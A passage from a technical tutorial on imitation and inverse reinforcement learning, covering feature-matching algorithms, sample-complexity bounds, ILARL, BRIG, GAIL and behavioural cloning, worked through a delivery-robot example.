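- Averages of B and C all have a travel time of 0.4, and the closest one to the expert is (0.4, 0.2), made of 80% C and 20% B. The margin is now 1.0 and the new weights are (−1, 0), a cost that rewards slowness. The cheapest policy is A.

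- An equal mix of A and the previous average has feature expectations (0.5, 0.2), exactly the expert's. The margin is zero and the algorithm stops.

The final mixture uses A on 50% of rounds, C on 40% and B on 10%. Its total true cost is 0.5 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 3.8, the same as the expert's, so the guarantee holds. But the algorithm had already found C, which has a true cost of 2.8, and mixed it with two worse policies to match the expert. None of the costs it tried resembled the true one.

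The mixture is essential to the proof. In the version of the algorithm that Gammelli and colleagues print, the output is the single policy on the list that best matches the expert's features. In the example that would be A, whose worst-case gap is 1.0 even though the algorithm stopped with a margin of zero. An engineer who wants a single policy can instead combine the mixture's members in each state, weighting each one by how often it goes there. If λ_j is the mixture weight of policy π^j, the combined policy is

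π̂(a | s) = Σ_j λ_j d^{π^j}(s, a) / Σ_j λ_j Σ_{a′} d^{π^j}(s, a′).

Zahavy and colleagues cite a theorem that this policy has the same feature expectations as the mixture.

### The projection method and the number of iterations

Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler algorithm, the projection method, which doesn't need a solver for step 2. It keeps a point x, an average of the feature expectations found so far, and uses x − μ(π_E) as the cost weights. It finds the policy that minimizes this cost, then moves x to the point nearest μ(π_E) on the line from x to the new policy's feature expectations. On the delivery example, this method produces the same three policies in the same order.

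How long can this take? Measure distances in total cost, and let D = √k / (1 − γ), which no distance between two policies can exceed when features lie between 0 and 1. The new policy is at least as cheap as the expert under the current weights, so its feature expectations lie at least as far along the direction from x to the expert as the expert's own do. Abbeel and Ng use this fact to bound the progress in each iteration. If the distance is t before an iteration and t′ after it, then

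t′² ≤ t² · D² / (D² + t²).

Taking reciprocals gives 1/t′² ≥ 1/t² + 1/D², so each iteration adds at least 1/D² to 1/t². After n iterations the distance is at most D/√n, and it reaches ε after at most

n = k / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

iterations. Abbeel and Ng's theorem has a further factor of order log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)), because their proof assumes that every iteration makes as little progress as the last one. For the robot, with k = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the formula without the logarithm allows 800 iterations. The example needed two after the starting policy.

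Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm by recognising that the projection method is the Frank–Wolfe method, published in 1956. The feature expectations that mixtures of policies can produce form a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners are the feature expectations of deterministic policies. With |A| actions and |S| states, there can be |A|^|S| corners, which is too many to list. The learner looks for the point in the polytope nearest to the expert. Frank–Wolfe finds it by repeatedly minimising a linear function over the polytope and moving toward the point that minimises it. Here, minimising a linear function means finding the policy with the lowest cost when the cost is linear in the features, which is what reinforcement learning does. Zahavy and colleagues note that, despite its name, the projection method doesn't need to project points onto this polytope.

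This connection also led to a faster algorithm. Policies that entered the mixture early may prove useless, and the plain method only dilutes them slowly, while a variant with "away steps" can reduce their weight directly. The variant's error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, so halving ε adds a fixed number of iterations, whereas the plain method needs four times as many. But the constant depends on the shape of the polytope, and Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound it from the properties of the task. In their tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, averaged over ten runs, the variant was clearly faster.

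Every iteration of either method solves a complete reinforcement-learning problem, and the analysis assumes that the solution is optimal and, usually, that the transition probabilities are known. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, observe that most papers treat learning these probabilities as a separate problem to be solved first. Ho and colleagues avoid solving a complete problem at every iteration by treating δ_C as an objective for the policy and reducing it in small steps, but their guarantee covers only local minima. The next section explains such methods, which update the cost and the policy together during training.

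### What the experiments measured

On the grid, Abbeel and Ng generated the true rewards themselves, so they could check the learner against them. About 90% of the blocks had zero reward, and each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few recorded trajectories, while three methods that copied actions needed far more. It needed even fewer when it was given the locations of the non-zero rewards. The comparison somewhat favors the algorithm because Abbeel and Ng scored the best policy in the set it returned, which a learner without access to the true reward couldn't have identified.

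Abbeel and Ng never specified a true reward for their driving experiment, and say they therefore can't report the algorithm's performance under it. One of the researchers drove on a simulated highway for two minutes in each of five styles, at a fixed speed faster than all other traffic. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, while the "nasty" style involved hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, and then someone chose a policy by inspection. Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm reproduced every style qualitatively.

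The published feature expectations allow a partial check. They cover only six of the 15 features, so the distances calculated from them are lower bounds. For the nice style, the learner is at least 0.05 from the expert per step. For the nasty style, it is at least 0.19 away, mostly because the expert spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner spent 32%. If the hidden reward had depended only on being in the middle lane, the learner would have fallen well short of the expert. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers the mixture, not a policy picked by eye.

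The nasty style also shows why the unit ball is useful. If the weights come from a simplex in which collisions can only add to the cost, no available cost explains such a driver. With the ball, the algorithm found a positive reward for collisions in the nasty style and a negative one in the nice style.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

So far the expert's feature expectations have been exact. In practice the learner estimates them by averaging over m independent recorded runs, each of which supplies one discounted average per feature. Suppose each of these numbers lies in an interval of width R. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of m of them misses its true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2 exp(−2mτ²/R²). The chance that at least one of k features misses is at most k times as large, which is the union bound. Setting this to δ and solving for m gives

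m = R² ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²).

With k = 10 features, an accuracy of τ = 0.01 for each and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the learner needs about 120,000 runs if features range from −1 to 1, which makes R = 2. Zahavy and colleagues' version of the lemma uses the constant for this range. If features range from 0 to 1, as the robot's do, about 30,000 runs are enough.

At this stage, going from 10 features to 10,000 only about doubles m. The number of features matters more when the learner combines the errors. If the weights lie in the unit ball, ten errors of 0.01 can combine into a distance of √10 × 0.01, or about 0.03. Keeping the distance to 0.01 takes ten times as many runs, or 1.2 million when R = 2. If the weights lie in the simplex, only the largest error matters, so the learner needs no extra runs.

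The horizon has a larger effect. An error of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.1 over an effective horizon of 10 and to 1 over a horizon of 100. Keeping the total error fixed while the horizon grows tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many runs. Abbeel and Ng's theorem combines these factors. It allows half of ε for estimation and half for stopping early, and concludes that

m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

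runs are enough for a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the delivery robot, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7,000 rounds. For the grid, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, reaching a total gap of 1 would take about 10 million trajectories, although a few were enough in the experiment. The theorem has to cover the least favourable expert and the least favourable weights, which makes it a poor guide to how much data a particular task needs.

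The factor k in this theorem comes from the Euclidean distance. Under Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the error in the cost is at most the largest error in any feature, so the factor isn't needed. The theorem of Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues requires only 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε² expert runs, where ε is the error per step. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists several recent bounds for linear settings that still depend on 1/ε², including one of order H²d/ε² for d features and H steps.

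Estimation can also produce a target that no policy can reach. The averages from a small sample may lie outside the polytope of possible feature expectations, for example if the courier had unusually lucky rounds. The learner then approaches the nearest point it can reach, and the margin may never fall below ε.

### A bound the learner can compute and a gap it can't

A learner that computes its worst-case gap from estimated feature expectations has to allow for error in both its own averages and the expert's. Suppose the robot ends up with policy A and has estimated every feature to within 0.01 for itself and for the expert. If the largest difference it measures is 0.1, in travel time, that difference could be off by 0.02, so the bound it can report under the simplex is 0.12.

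More demonstrations and test runs would bring the bound down to 1.0, but not to the true gap of 0.6. Even with exact feature expectations, if the weights lie in the simplex, the gap can be anywhere between the smallest and largest single-feature differences, each divided by 1 − γ. That range is 0 to 1.0 for A and −1.0 to 4.0 for B. The hidden weights determine where in the range the true gap lies.

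The bound is also guaranteed only if the true cost is in the class. Demonstrations can't test this if the expert may be suboptimal, because any behaviour is then compatible with any cost. If the courier also cares about noise, and noise isn't a feature, nothing in the robot's calculation will show that it's missing.

### Beyond linear costs

The worst-case gap bounds the true gap for any class that contains the true cost, linear or not. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) use this bound in *MobILE*, where the learner sees only the states that the expert visited. They assume that the true cost belongs to a class F of possibly non-linear functions of the state. For a finite class, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of costs, |F|. This again follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, now taken over costs instead of features. With a million candidate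 costs that take values between 0 and 1, estimating the expert's average under all of them to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 88,000 runs.

For infinite classes, the worst-case gap often turns out to be a familiar distance between the two occupancy measures. Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues list three cases:

- If C contains every cost between −1 and 1, the distance is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences at all state-action pairs. It makes the weakest assumption and needs the most data.

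- If C contains every cost that changes no faster than its inputs do (a 1-Lipschitz function), the distance is the Wasserstein distance. It measures how far one would have to move the learner's visits to turn them into the expert's. Passing 51 centimetres from a pedestrian instead of 50 then makes little difference, whereas total variation treats the two as unrelated.

- If C is the unit ball of a kernel space, the distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. This is the linear case again with a very long, possibly infinite, feature list that a similarity function defines implicitly. Kidambi and colleagues use this class in their experiments because the worst cost has an exact formula.

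*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) also considers costs computed by a neural network from the features. A network can represent many costs that a short weighted sum can't, which makes realisability more plausible. However, the worst-case gap no longer has an exact formula, so the algorithm has to search for the worst cost by training the network. If the search stops too early, it finds a gap smaller than δ_C, which isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true gap even if the true cost is in the class.

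## How a learned cost stands in for the true cost during training

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the best policy for one learned cost before it constructs the next. Most later algorithms change the cost and the policy together in small steps. In round k they hold a learned cost c_k = Φw_k and a policy π^k, and they adjust both before the next round. No step uses the true cost, yet the average gap to the expert under the true cost still shrinks. (From here on, d without a superscript is the number of features, because k now counts rounds.)

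### Splitting the hidden gap in two

In round k, the learner's true cost per step exceeds the expert's by ⟨c_true, d^{π^k} − d^{π_E}⟩. Adding and subtracting the learned cost gives

⟨c_true, d^{π^k} − d^{π_E}⟩ = ⟨c_k, d^{π^k} − d^{π_E}⟩ + ⟨c_true − c_k, d^{π^k} − d^{π_E}⟩.

Both costs are weighted sums of the same features, so c_true − c_k = Φ(w_true − w_k). Summing over K rounds then gives

Σ_k ⟨c_true, d^{π^k} − d^{π_E}⟩ = Σ_k ⟨c_k, d^{π^k} − d^{π_E}⟩ + Σ_k ⟨w_true − w_k, Φᵀ(d^{π^k} − d^{π_E})⟩.

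The left side is the cumulative regret from earlier, multiplied by 1 − γ. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher took the idea from *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, by Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, and extended it from problems with a fixed number of steps and a table of states to discounted problems with features.

The two sums describe a game between two update rules, which theorists call players. The policy player picks π^k to keep the learned cost low. The first sum is its regret against the expert, which is how much the learned cost of its policies exceeds that of the expert's policy. The true cost doesn't appear in this sum. If the policy player can find the policy with the lowest cost under c_k in every round, no term is positive, because the expert's policy was also available. If it can't, it can use a no-regret algorithm, whose regret against every fixed policy grows more slowly than K. This includes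 the expert's policy, so the learner doesn't need to know it.

The cost player picks w_k and tries to make the learner look worse than the expert. Write Δ_k = μ(π^k) − μ(π_E) for the difference in feature expectations, which equals Φᵀ(d^{π^k} − d^{π_E}). The cost player earns w_k · Δ_k in round k, and the second sum is how much more it would have earned by choosing w_true every time. This sum does contain the unknown weights. But a simple rule keeps it small for every weight vector in the unit ball at once, and w_true is one of them. The rule is online gradient ascent:

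w_{k+1} = Π( w_k + α Δ_k ),

where α is a step size and Π moves a vector that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. The rule puts more weight on features that the learner has more of than the expert, and less on the others.

To see why it works, pick any w in the ball. Moving a point back into the ball can't take it farther from w, so

‖w_{k+1} − w‖² ≤ ‖w_k − w‖² − 2α (w − w_k) · Δ_k + α² ‖Δ_k‖².

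Solving for the middle term bounds one round's regret:

(w − w_k) · Δ_k ≤ ( ‖w_k − w‖² − ‖w_{k+1} − w‖² ) / (2α) + (α/2) ‖Δ_k‖².

When we add up the rounds, all the squared distances cancel except the first and last. If the weights start at zero and no Δ_k is longer than 2, the total is at most 1/(2α) + 2αK. Setting α = 1/(2√K) makes this bound 2√K, so the average per round is at most 2/√K. After 10,000 rounds, the average is at most 0.02, whatever the true weights are.

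w_k does not need to approach w_true. The cost player needs a payoff about as high as w_true would have given, and quite different weights can achieve that. Once the learner's features match the expert's, Δ_k is zero and all weights give the same payoff.

### Two gradient steps for the delivery robot

Suppose the cost player starts with weights (1, 0), which count only travel time, and the robot is using policy B. B's features differ from the expert's by (−0.1, 0.4). With a step size of 0.5, each update adds (−0.05, 0.2) to the weights. The gaps below are per step.

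| Round | Learned weights | B's gap under the learned cost | Cost player's regret | B's true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | (0.95, 0.2) | −0.015 | 0.115 | 0.100 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.100 |

In every row, the two middle numbers add up to the true gap, which the learner can't see. In the first round, B looks better than the expert. After two updates it looks worse, so a policy player can now reduce the learned cost by leaving B. The learned weights (0.9, 0.4) are still some way from the true (0.6, 0.4) and put more than twice as much weight on time as on near-collisions, but they are accurate enough to show that B is worse than the expert.

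### Why the average policy drifts back to the expert

Under the weights (0.9, 0.4), C has the lowest cost of the three policies, at 0.40 per step against the expert's 0.53. The algorithm continues, and because C has less of both features than the expert, each round with C lowers both weights by 0.05. After nine rounds the weights are (0.45, −0.05), and the negative second weight rewards near-collisions. B now has the lowest cost. One round of B raises the second weight to 0.15, and C has the lowest cost again. The weight on travel time keeps falling, and once it is also negative, the slow policy A sometimes has the lowest cost.

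The robot can't gain anything from C in the long run. No step in this example leaves the ball, so the current weights equal the starting weights plus 0.5 times the sum of all the differences Δ_k. Two points in the ball are at most 2 apart, so the length of that sum is at most 4, and after 1,000 rounds the length of the average difference is at most 0.004. Only one mixture of A, B and C has an average difference of zero. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm ended with this mixture, which costs more than C alone.

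The same result holds for any problem whose weights lie in the unit ball. The two players' regrets together bound the sum of w · Δ_k for every w in the ball, and the largest value of this sum is the length of ΣΔ_k. If both regrets grow more slowly than K, the average Δ_k must go to zero, whether the learner was doing worse or better than the expert.

If the weights come from the simplex, C remains the lowest-cost policy. A round with C still lowers both weights by 0.05, but the projection back onto weights that sum to one adds 0.05 to each, so the weights don't change and the robot keeps its advantage. As before, this requires the extra assumption that neither slowness nor near-collisions can be good.

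### ILARL, an algorithm that has to explore

In the robot example, the policy player chose among three policies with known features, but a real learner has to find out what its actions lead to. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher address this with an algorithm called ILARL (Imitation Learning via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). "Adversarial" refers to the cost, which changes from round to round in response to the learner's behaviour.

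The analysis assumes a linear MDP, in which the true cost and the transition probabilities are both linear in the features. The transition probabilities are P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · m(s′), where the learner knows φ but not m. For any value function V, the expected value of the next state is then φ(s, a) · Σ_{s′} m(s′)V(s′). The sum is a vector with one number for each of the d features, so the learner can estimate this expected value by fitting d coefficients, even if there are billions of states. This assumption is much stronger than assuming only that the cost is linear. For example, a delivery robot's travel time and near-collisions might determine its cost without determining which street it reaches next.

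ILARL first estimates μ(π_E) from the expert's recordings. It then works in batches:

1. Run the current policy until there are τ sampled state-action pairs, each with the state that followed. Average their features to estimate μ(π^k).

2. Take a gradient step on the cost weights, using the two estimates.

3. Estimate the policy's action values Q under the learned cost. The estimate for a pair is its learned cost, plus γ times the predicted value of the next state, minus a bonus that is large where data are scarce.

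4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 τ times on the same data and average the estimates of Q.

5. Choose each action with probability proportional to exp(−η × the sum of its average Q estimates from all batches so far), where η is a step size. Start the next batch.

The bonus in step 3, β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), makes the robot explore. Here Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the batch, and β is a constant. With one feature per state-action pair, the bonus simplifies to β/√(1 + n) after n visits to that pair. It lowers the estimated cost of an untried turn by β and that of a turn tried 99 times by β/10. The policy therefore favors untried actions until there is enough data to evaluate them.

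Longer batches give better estimates, with errors that shrink like 1/√τ. But the policy changes only K/τ times in K rounds, which adds an error that grows like √(τ/K). The two errors balance when τ is proportional to √K. Both are then of order K^{−1/4}, which explains the slow rate mentioned earlier.

### Why training can't remove the error in the demonstrations

The theorem for ILARL has two error terms. The algorithm is (ε + ε_E)-suboptimal after about

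d³ log|A| / ((1 − γ)⁸ ε⁴)

sampled state-action pairs and about 2d log(2d) / ((1 − γ)² ε_E²) expert demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. Here |A| is the number of actions. More training reduces ε, and more demonstrations reduce ε_E.

The two stay separate because the learner collects new data about itself in every round but uses the same recordings of the expert throughout. Suppose the courier's recorded rounds were slightly slow, making her average travel time appear to be 0.53 instead of 0.50. With unit-ball weights, the robot will match 0.53. Its true cost will then be 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 per step above hers, or 0.18 in total, and further training won't reduce this gap. In the proof, this error has the same sign in every round, so averaging over rounds leaves it unchanged, while random errors in the learner's own features tend to cancel.

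The high-probability version of the theorem requires 8d ln(d/δ) / ((1 − γ)² ε_E²) recorded runs. With d = 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε_E = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is about 170,000 runs.

### BRIG, which shows the policy player the cost first

For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher improve the result by changing the order in which the players update. In ILARL, the policy player responds to a cost that the cost player has already replaced. In BRIG (Best Response Imitation learninG), the cost player updates first, and the policy player then chooses the policy with the lowest estimated cost under the new weights.

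The order matters a great deal for a player that always picks the policy with the lowest cost. Suppose the robot's weights alternate between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the learned cost penalises slowness in one round and rewards it in the next. A robot that responds to the previous round's cost uses the slow policy A when the current cost penalises slowness and the fast policy C when it rewards slowness. It loses 0.1 per step to the expert in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to K. If it sees the current cost first, it gains 0.1 per step instead.

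BRIG's policy player is LSVI-UCB, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that other researchers designed for a fixed cost. It works backwards from the last step, fits the value of each step by regression on all past data, and subtracts an exploration bonus. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher prove that its regret is still of order √K when the costs change arbitrarily, as long as it is given each cost in advance. BRIG therefore needs about d³H⁴/ε² runs in the environment and about 2H²d log(2d)/ε_E² demonstrations. ILARL would need about d³H⁶/ε⁴ runs on the same problem.

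As printed, BRIG keeps each weight between 0 and 1 instead of inside the unit ball. The cost player's bound covers only weights in the set it searches, so the guarantee applies only to true costs with non-negative weights.

The trick doesn't work for discounted problems. They have no last step to work back from, so ILARL builds each estimate of Q from the previous round's estimate. This works only if consecutive policies visit similar states. A policy that always picks the action with the lowest estimated Q may change completely between rounds, and the proof then doesn't bound the resulting error.

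### Tests in a square with a hill in the middle

Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher tested ILARL on a two-dimensional square in which an agent starts in the upper left corner and must reach the lower right. The cost falls as the agent approaches the goal, with a high-cost region in the centre and a reward of 100 at the goal. In the main experiment, the environment replaced the agent's action with a push toward the centre 10% of the time.

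The true cost is an exact weighted sum of ten features, including the agent's coordinates, their squares and an indicator for the goal. Its weight vector has a length of about 128, so it must be divided by that number to fit in the unit ball. The paper acknowledges that the transitions aren't linear in these features, so the experiment tests ILARL on a problem that the theorem doesn't cover.

The expert took a trained agent's action half the time and a random action otherwise. The learners received one or two of the expert's trajectories. With one trajectory, ILARL and all five competing methods that act in the environment outperformed behavioural cloning. With two, only ILARL and one competitor did. ILARL had the highest return in both cases, matched the expert, and needed the fewest runs in the environment. In a second experiment, with a deterministic expert and a single trajectory, ILARL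 matched behavioural cloning at all three noise levels tested (0%, 5% and 10%).

These results provide little evidence about the sample sizes in the theorem, because the batches held only five trajectories. The efficiency comparison also depends on settings. The experimenters used batches of 6,144 states for three of the competing methods because smaller batches gave worse results, and methods that update so rarely will look slow on a plot of return against runs.

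The test of BRIG was even smaller, with a single decision and ten recorded expert actions. BRIG needed fewer interactions than ILARL. A one-step task has no transitions to learn, so the experiment isolates the effect of changing the order of moves.

### From ε⁻⁵ to ε⁻² in three years

ILARL improved on proximal point imitation learning, which Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues published in 2022. That algorithm plays the same game, but in each round it fits the cost weights and the Q-function together, by maximising a single concave function of both, instead of alternating between them. It then multiplies each action's probability by exp(−αQ), where α is again a step size, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Fitting the cost weights and the Q-function together avoids the instability that alternating updates often cause.

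If every fit were exact, the gap would shrink like 1/K after K rounds, so about 1/ε rounds would be enough. But each fit has an error, and the bound includes the square root of that error, so the error has to be below ε² to keep this term below ε. Stochastic gradient ascent reaches an error of order 1/√T after T steps, so each fit needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. Over about 1/ε rounds, this requires on the order of 1/ε⁵ transitions.

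The proof also assumes that every policy used in training explores all directions of the feature space. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under each policy must be at least some β > 0, a condition known as persistent excitation (this β is unrelated to the constant in ILARL's bonus). Ordinary policies violate this condition. For example, with one feature per state-action pair, if a robot never turns left at some corner, the feature for that turn averages zero, so β is zero and the bound, which contains 1/β⁶, is infinite. Even in the best case, β is at most 1/d, because the d eigenvalues add up to at most 1 under the paper's scaling of the features, and the bound therefore grows at least like d⁸. ILARL's exploration bonus makes the assumption unnecessary.

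Moulin and colleagues then reached 1/ε² for discounted problems in 2025. ILARL can't reuse old data, because it clips its value estimates to keep them in range, and clipping makes the set of policies it might produce too complicated for the proof to handle. So it collects a fresh batch for every policy. Moulin and colleagues instead limit the estimates by adding an imaginary state, which they call heaven, where the reward is always maximal. When the learner has little data on a state-action pair, it computes its estimates as if that pair will probably lead to heaven. The pair's estimate is then close to a fixed maximum, whatever the regression predicts. The policies stay simple enough that the learner can use all its past data in every round, and each policy can be stored as a vector of d numbers and a d × d matrix.

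The table compares the bounds on the number of interactions, without constants or logarithms. H is the fixed number of steps for BRIG and the effective horizon in the other rows. The last column uses d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, with β at its best possible value of 1/10.

| Result | Interactions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal point imitation learning (2022) | d²H⁹ / (β⁶ε⁵) | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| ILARL (2024) | d³H⁸ / ε⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
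| BRIG (2024), fixed number of steps | d³H⁴ / ε² | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Moulin and colleagues (2025) | d³H^{9/2} / ε² | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| Lower bound, features alone | dH² / ε² | 4 × 10³ |

Running an algorithm for 10¹² interactions would be impractical for a task with ten features, and the experiments needed far fewer. All four algorithms still need on the order of 1/ε² expert demonstrations, because none of the improvements concerns the estimate of the expert's features.

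### Two small worlds that set the limits

The lower bound in the last row comes from Moulin and colleagues, whose learner observes only the expert's reward features. They use separate features for the reward and the transitions. For example, the robot could have two features for a delivery's cost and many more for where its actions lead.

The proof that the learner must act in the environment uses two states. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the bad state gives 0. In the bad state, all actions have the same effect. In the good state, every action can lead to the bad state, but the probability is slightly lower, by an amount x, for one special action. The expert always takes this action, but the recordings of the expert don't show which one it is.

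The learner has to find the special action by trying the actions. Suppose the ordinary risk is about 1/H per step and the special action's risk differs from it by x. Missing the special action then reduces total reward by an amount of order xH², so a gap of ε corresponds to x of order ε/H². Telling the two risks apart takes on the order of 1/(Hx²) attempts, which is H³/ε². The learner has to do this for each of the |A| actions, and each run supplies about H attempts, so it needs on the order of |A|H²/ε² runs. The construction has d = 2 + 2|A| features, so this is the dH²/ε² in the table.

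The lower bound on expert samples uses a pair of worlds, each with one good state and one bad state. The first state is good in world 0, and the second is good in world 1. The transitions are the same in both worlds, and one special action makes it slightly easier to stay in the first state. An optimal expert takes that action in world 0 and spends a fraction 1/2 + x of its time in the first state, where x is small and positive. In world 1 it avoids the action and spends exactly half its time in each state. Telling these two frequencies apart takes about 1/x² samples. A wrong guess loses reward on the order of W·H·x, where W is the largest reward, so reaching a gap of ε takes about W²H²/ε² samples. The algorithm of Moulin and colleagues matches this number up to logarithmic factors.

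If the recordings included actions, a learner could solve the second problem from a single observation of the expert's action in the first state. So these lower bounds don't apply to every learner that sees actions. But ILARL and BRIG use only the average features of the demonstrations, so they ignore the recorded actions except where a feature reflects them.

### Faster rates for a different target

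*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) seemed to go below these limits. It proves that the error shrinks at a rate of 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithms, for K runs in the environment and N expert trajectories. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes only about 1/ε runs and 1/ε trajectories, even if the expert acts randomly.

The algorithm adds a penalty for each player. The cost player, which picks rewards in the paper's notation, has a quadratic penalty equal to α/2 times the average squared reward over a mixture of the expert's and the learner's visits. The policy player's penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between its policy and a reference policy. The task has a fixed number of steps. The rewards lie between −1 and 1 and come from a convex class, which need not be linear. The learner's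 class of value functions must contain the result of one exact planning step for any reward in the reward class, an assumption called Bellman completeness. The theorem also assumes that both classes are limited in size and that both penalties stay fixed as the amount of data grows.

The penalties help because they add curvature. The quadratic penalty makes the cost player's payoff curve downward instead of being linear in the weights, so its regret can grow like log K rather than √K. The KL penalty similarly makes the policy player's loss in each round proportional to the square of the uncertainty in its value estimates, rather than to the uncertainty itself. If the uncertainty falls like 1/√k, it adds up to about 200 over 10,000 rounds, while its squares add up to about 10.

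The result doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because Zhou and colleagues bound the gap in the penalised game, while the lower bounds concern the plain gap in true cost. Suppose that some reward in the class exposes a plain gap of G and has an average squared value of m. The penalised player can scale that reward by any factor s between 0 and 1, and it earns sG − αs²m/2. The best factor is s = G/(αm) if this is below 1, which gives a payoff of G²/(2αm). With α = 1 and m = 0.25, a plain gap of 0.1 gives a payoff of 0.02, and a plain gap of 0.01 gives only 0.0002.

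So a policy can have a small penalised gap but a much larger plain one. If the penalised gap shrinks like 1/N, this argument guarantees only that the plain gap shrinks like 1/√N, which again means about 1/ε² demonstrations. The KL penalty adds a further bias, because a policy can make up for a worse return by staying closer to the reference. Zhou and colleagues say that their rates don't transfer directly to the unpenalised problem. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an engineer who cares about the true cost needs fewer demonstrations, but it does help explain why such penalties make training more stable.

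### A neural network as the cost player

The best-known practical version of the game is older than most of this theory. In generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, the cost player is a neural network. The network receives a state-action pair and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Training alternates between two steps:

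1. Run the current policy, and train the network to tell the learner's pairs from the recorded expert pairs.

2. Use log D(s, a) as the cost of each pair, and improve the policy under this cost with a reinforcement-learning update that limits how far the policy can move. A bonus for randomness in the policy encourages exploration.

If the network were perfect, D would be the learner's share of the visits to a pair, d^π / (d^π + d^{π_E}). Suppose the robot spends 30% of its time driving close to shop fronts and the courier spends 10%. Then D is 0.75 there, and the cost is ln 0.75 = −0.29. Where the robot spends 10% of its time and the courier spends 30%, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. The robot can lower its learned cost by spending less time near the shop fronts and more time where the courier goes.

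Once the robot visits every pair exactly as often as the courier, D is 1/2 everywhere and the learned cost is the same for all behaviour. The network then contains no information about what the courier cares about, even though the robot performs exactly as well as she does under every possible cost. Similarly, in the linear version, the weights could take any values once the features matched.

Zhou and colleagues describe GAIL's objective as a Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, plus an entropy term for the policy. The divergence is zero only if the two measures are equal, so minimizing it, like using the unit ball, trains the policy to match the expert rather than beat it. If the divergence is J, the absolute differences between the occupancy measures add up to at most √(8J), so the total gap is at most √(8J)/(1 − γ) for any cost between −1 and 1, linear or not.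 With J = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that bound is about 2.8.

This bound needs the true divergence, and a trained network gives only an estimate of it. The split into two sums still holds for any sequence of learned costs, but the second sum is small only if the network's costs distinguish the learner from the expert about as well as the true cost would. Gradient ascent guarantees this for weights in a ball, but not for the weights of a neural network, where training can settle on a poor solution. With few demonstrations, the network can also memorise the expert's recorded pairs and label everything else as the learner's, including behaviour the expert would have approved of. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which penalties on the network made a substantial difference, especially on harder tasks. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher list GAIL among the methods that are popular in practice but have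 no theoretical guarantees, and in their own comparison they replaced its network with a linear model.

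## Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions without learning a cost. Its guarantee covers every bounded cost at once, so nobody has to list the features that matter or assume that the true cost is linear in them. It instead assumes that the policy class, the set of policies from which the learner chooses, contains the expert's policy. Cloning also needs the expert's actions, so it can't work from the features-only demonstrations described earlier. From here on, unless stated otherwise, a task lasts a fixed number of steps H without discounting, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1.

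### Close trajectories have close costs

A trajectory τ is the full record of one run: s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to a_H. Write P_π(τ) for its probability under the learner's policy, P_E(τ) for its probability under the expert's, and c(τ) for its total cost. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV = ½ Σ_τ | P_π(τ) − P_E(τ) |,

where the factor ½ keeps the distance between 0 and 1. If every total cost lies between 0 and R, then

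J(π; c) − J(π_E; c) = Σ_τ c(τ) [ P_π(τ) − P_E(τ) ] ≤ R · TV.

To prove the inequality, we first drop every term whose bracket is negative. This can only raise the sum, because costs are at least 0. We then replace c(τ) with R in the remaining terms, which leaves R times the sum of the positive brackets. Both distributions sum to one, so the positive brackets and the negative ones have the same total size, which is TV.

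The proof uses only the range of the cost. If the robot's 20-step runs are within 0.02 of the courier's in total variation, its total cost is at most 0.4 above hers. This bound holds whether the true cost concerns travel time, near-collisions or noise, as long as the states and actions determine it. The cost may even depend on the order of events, such as whether the robot rang the bell before it left the parcel, which occupancy measures don't record.

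### A surrogate loss is not a learned cost

The learner doesn't know P_E, so it can't compute this distance and minimises a surrogate loss instead. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) writes this loss as ℓ(s, π). A typical choice is the probability that π's action in state s differs from the expert's.

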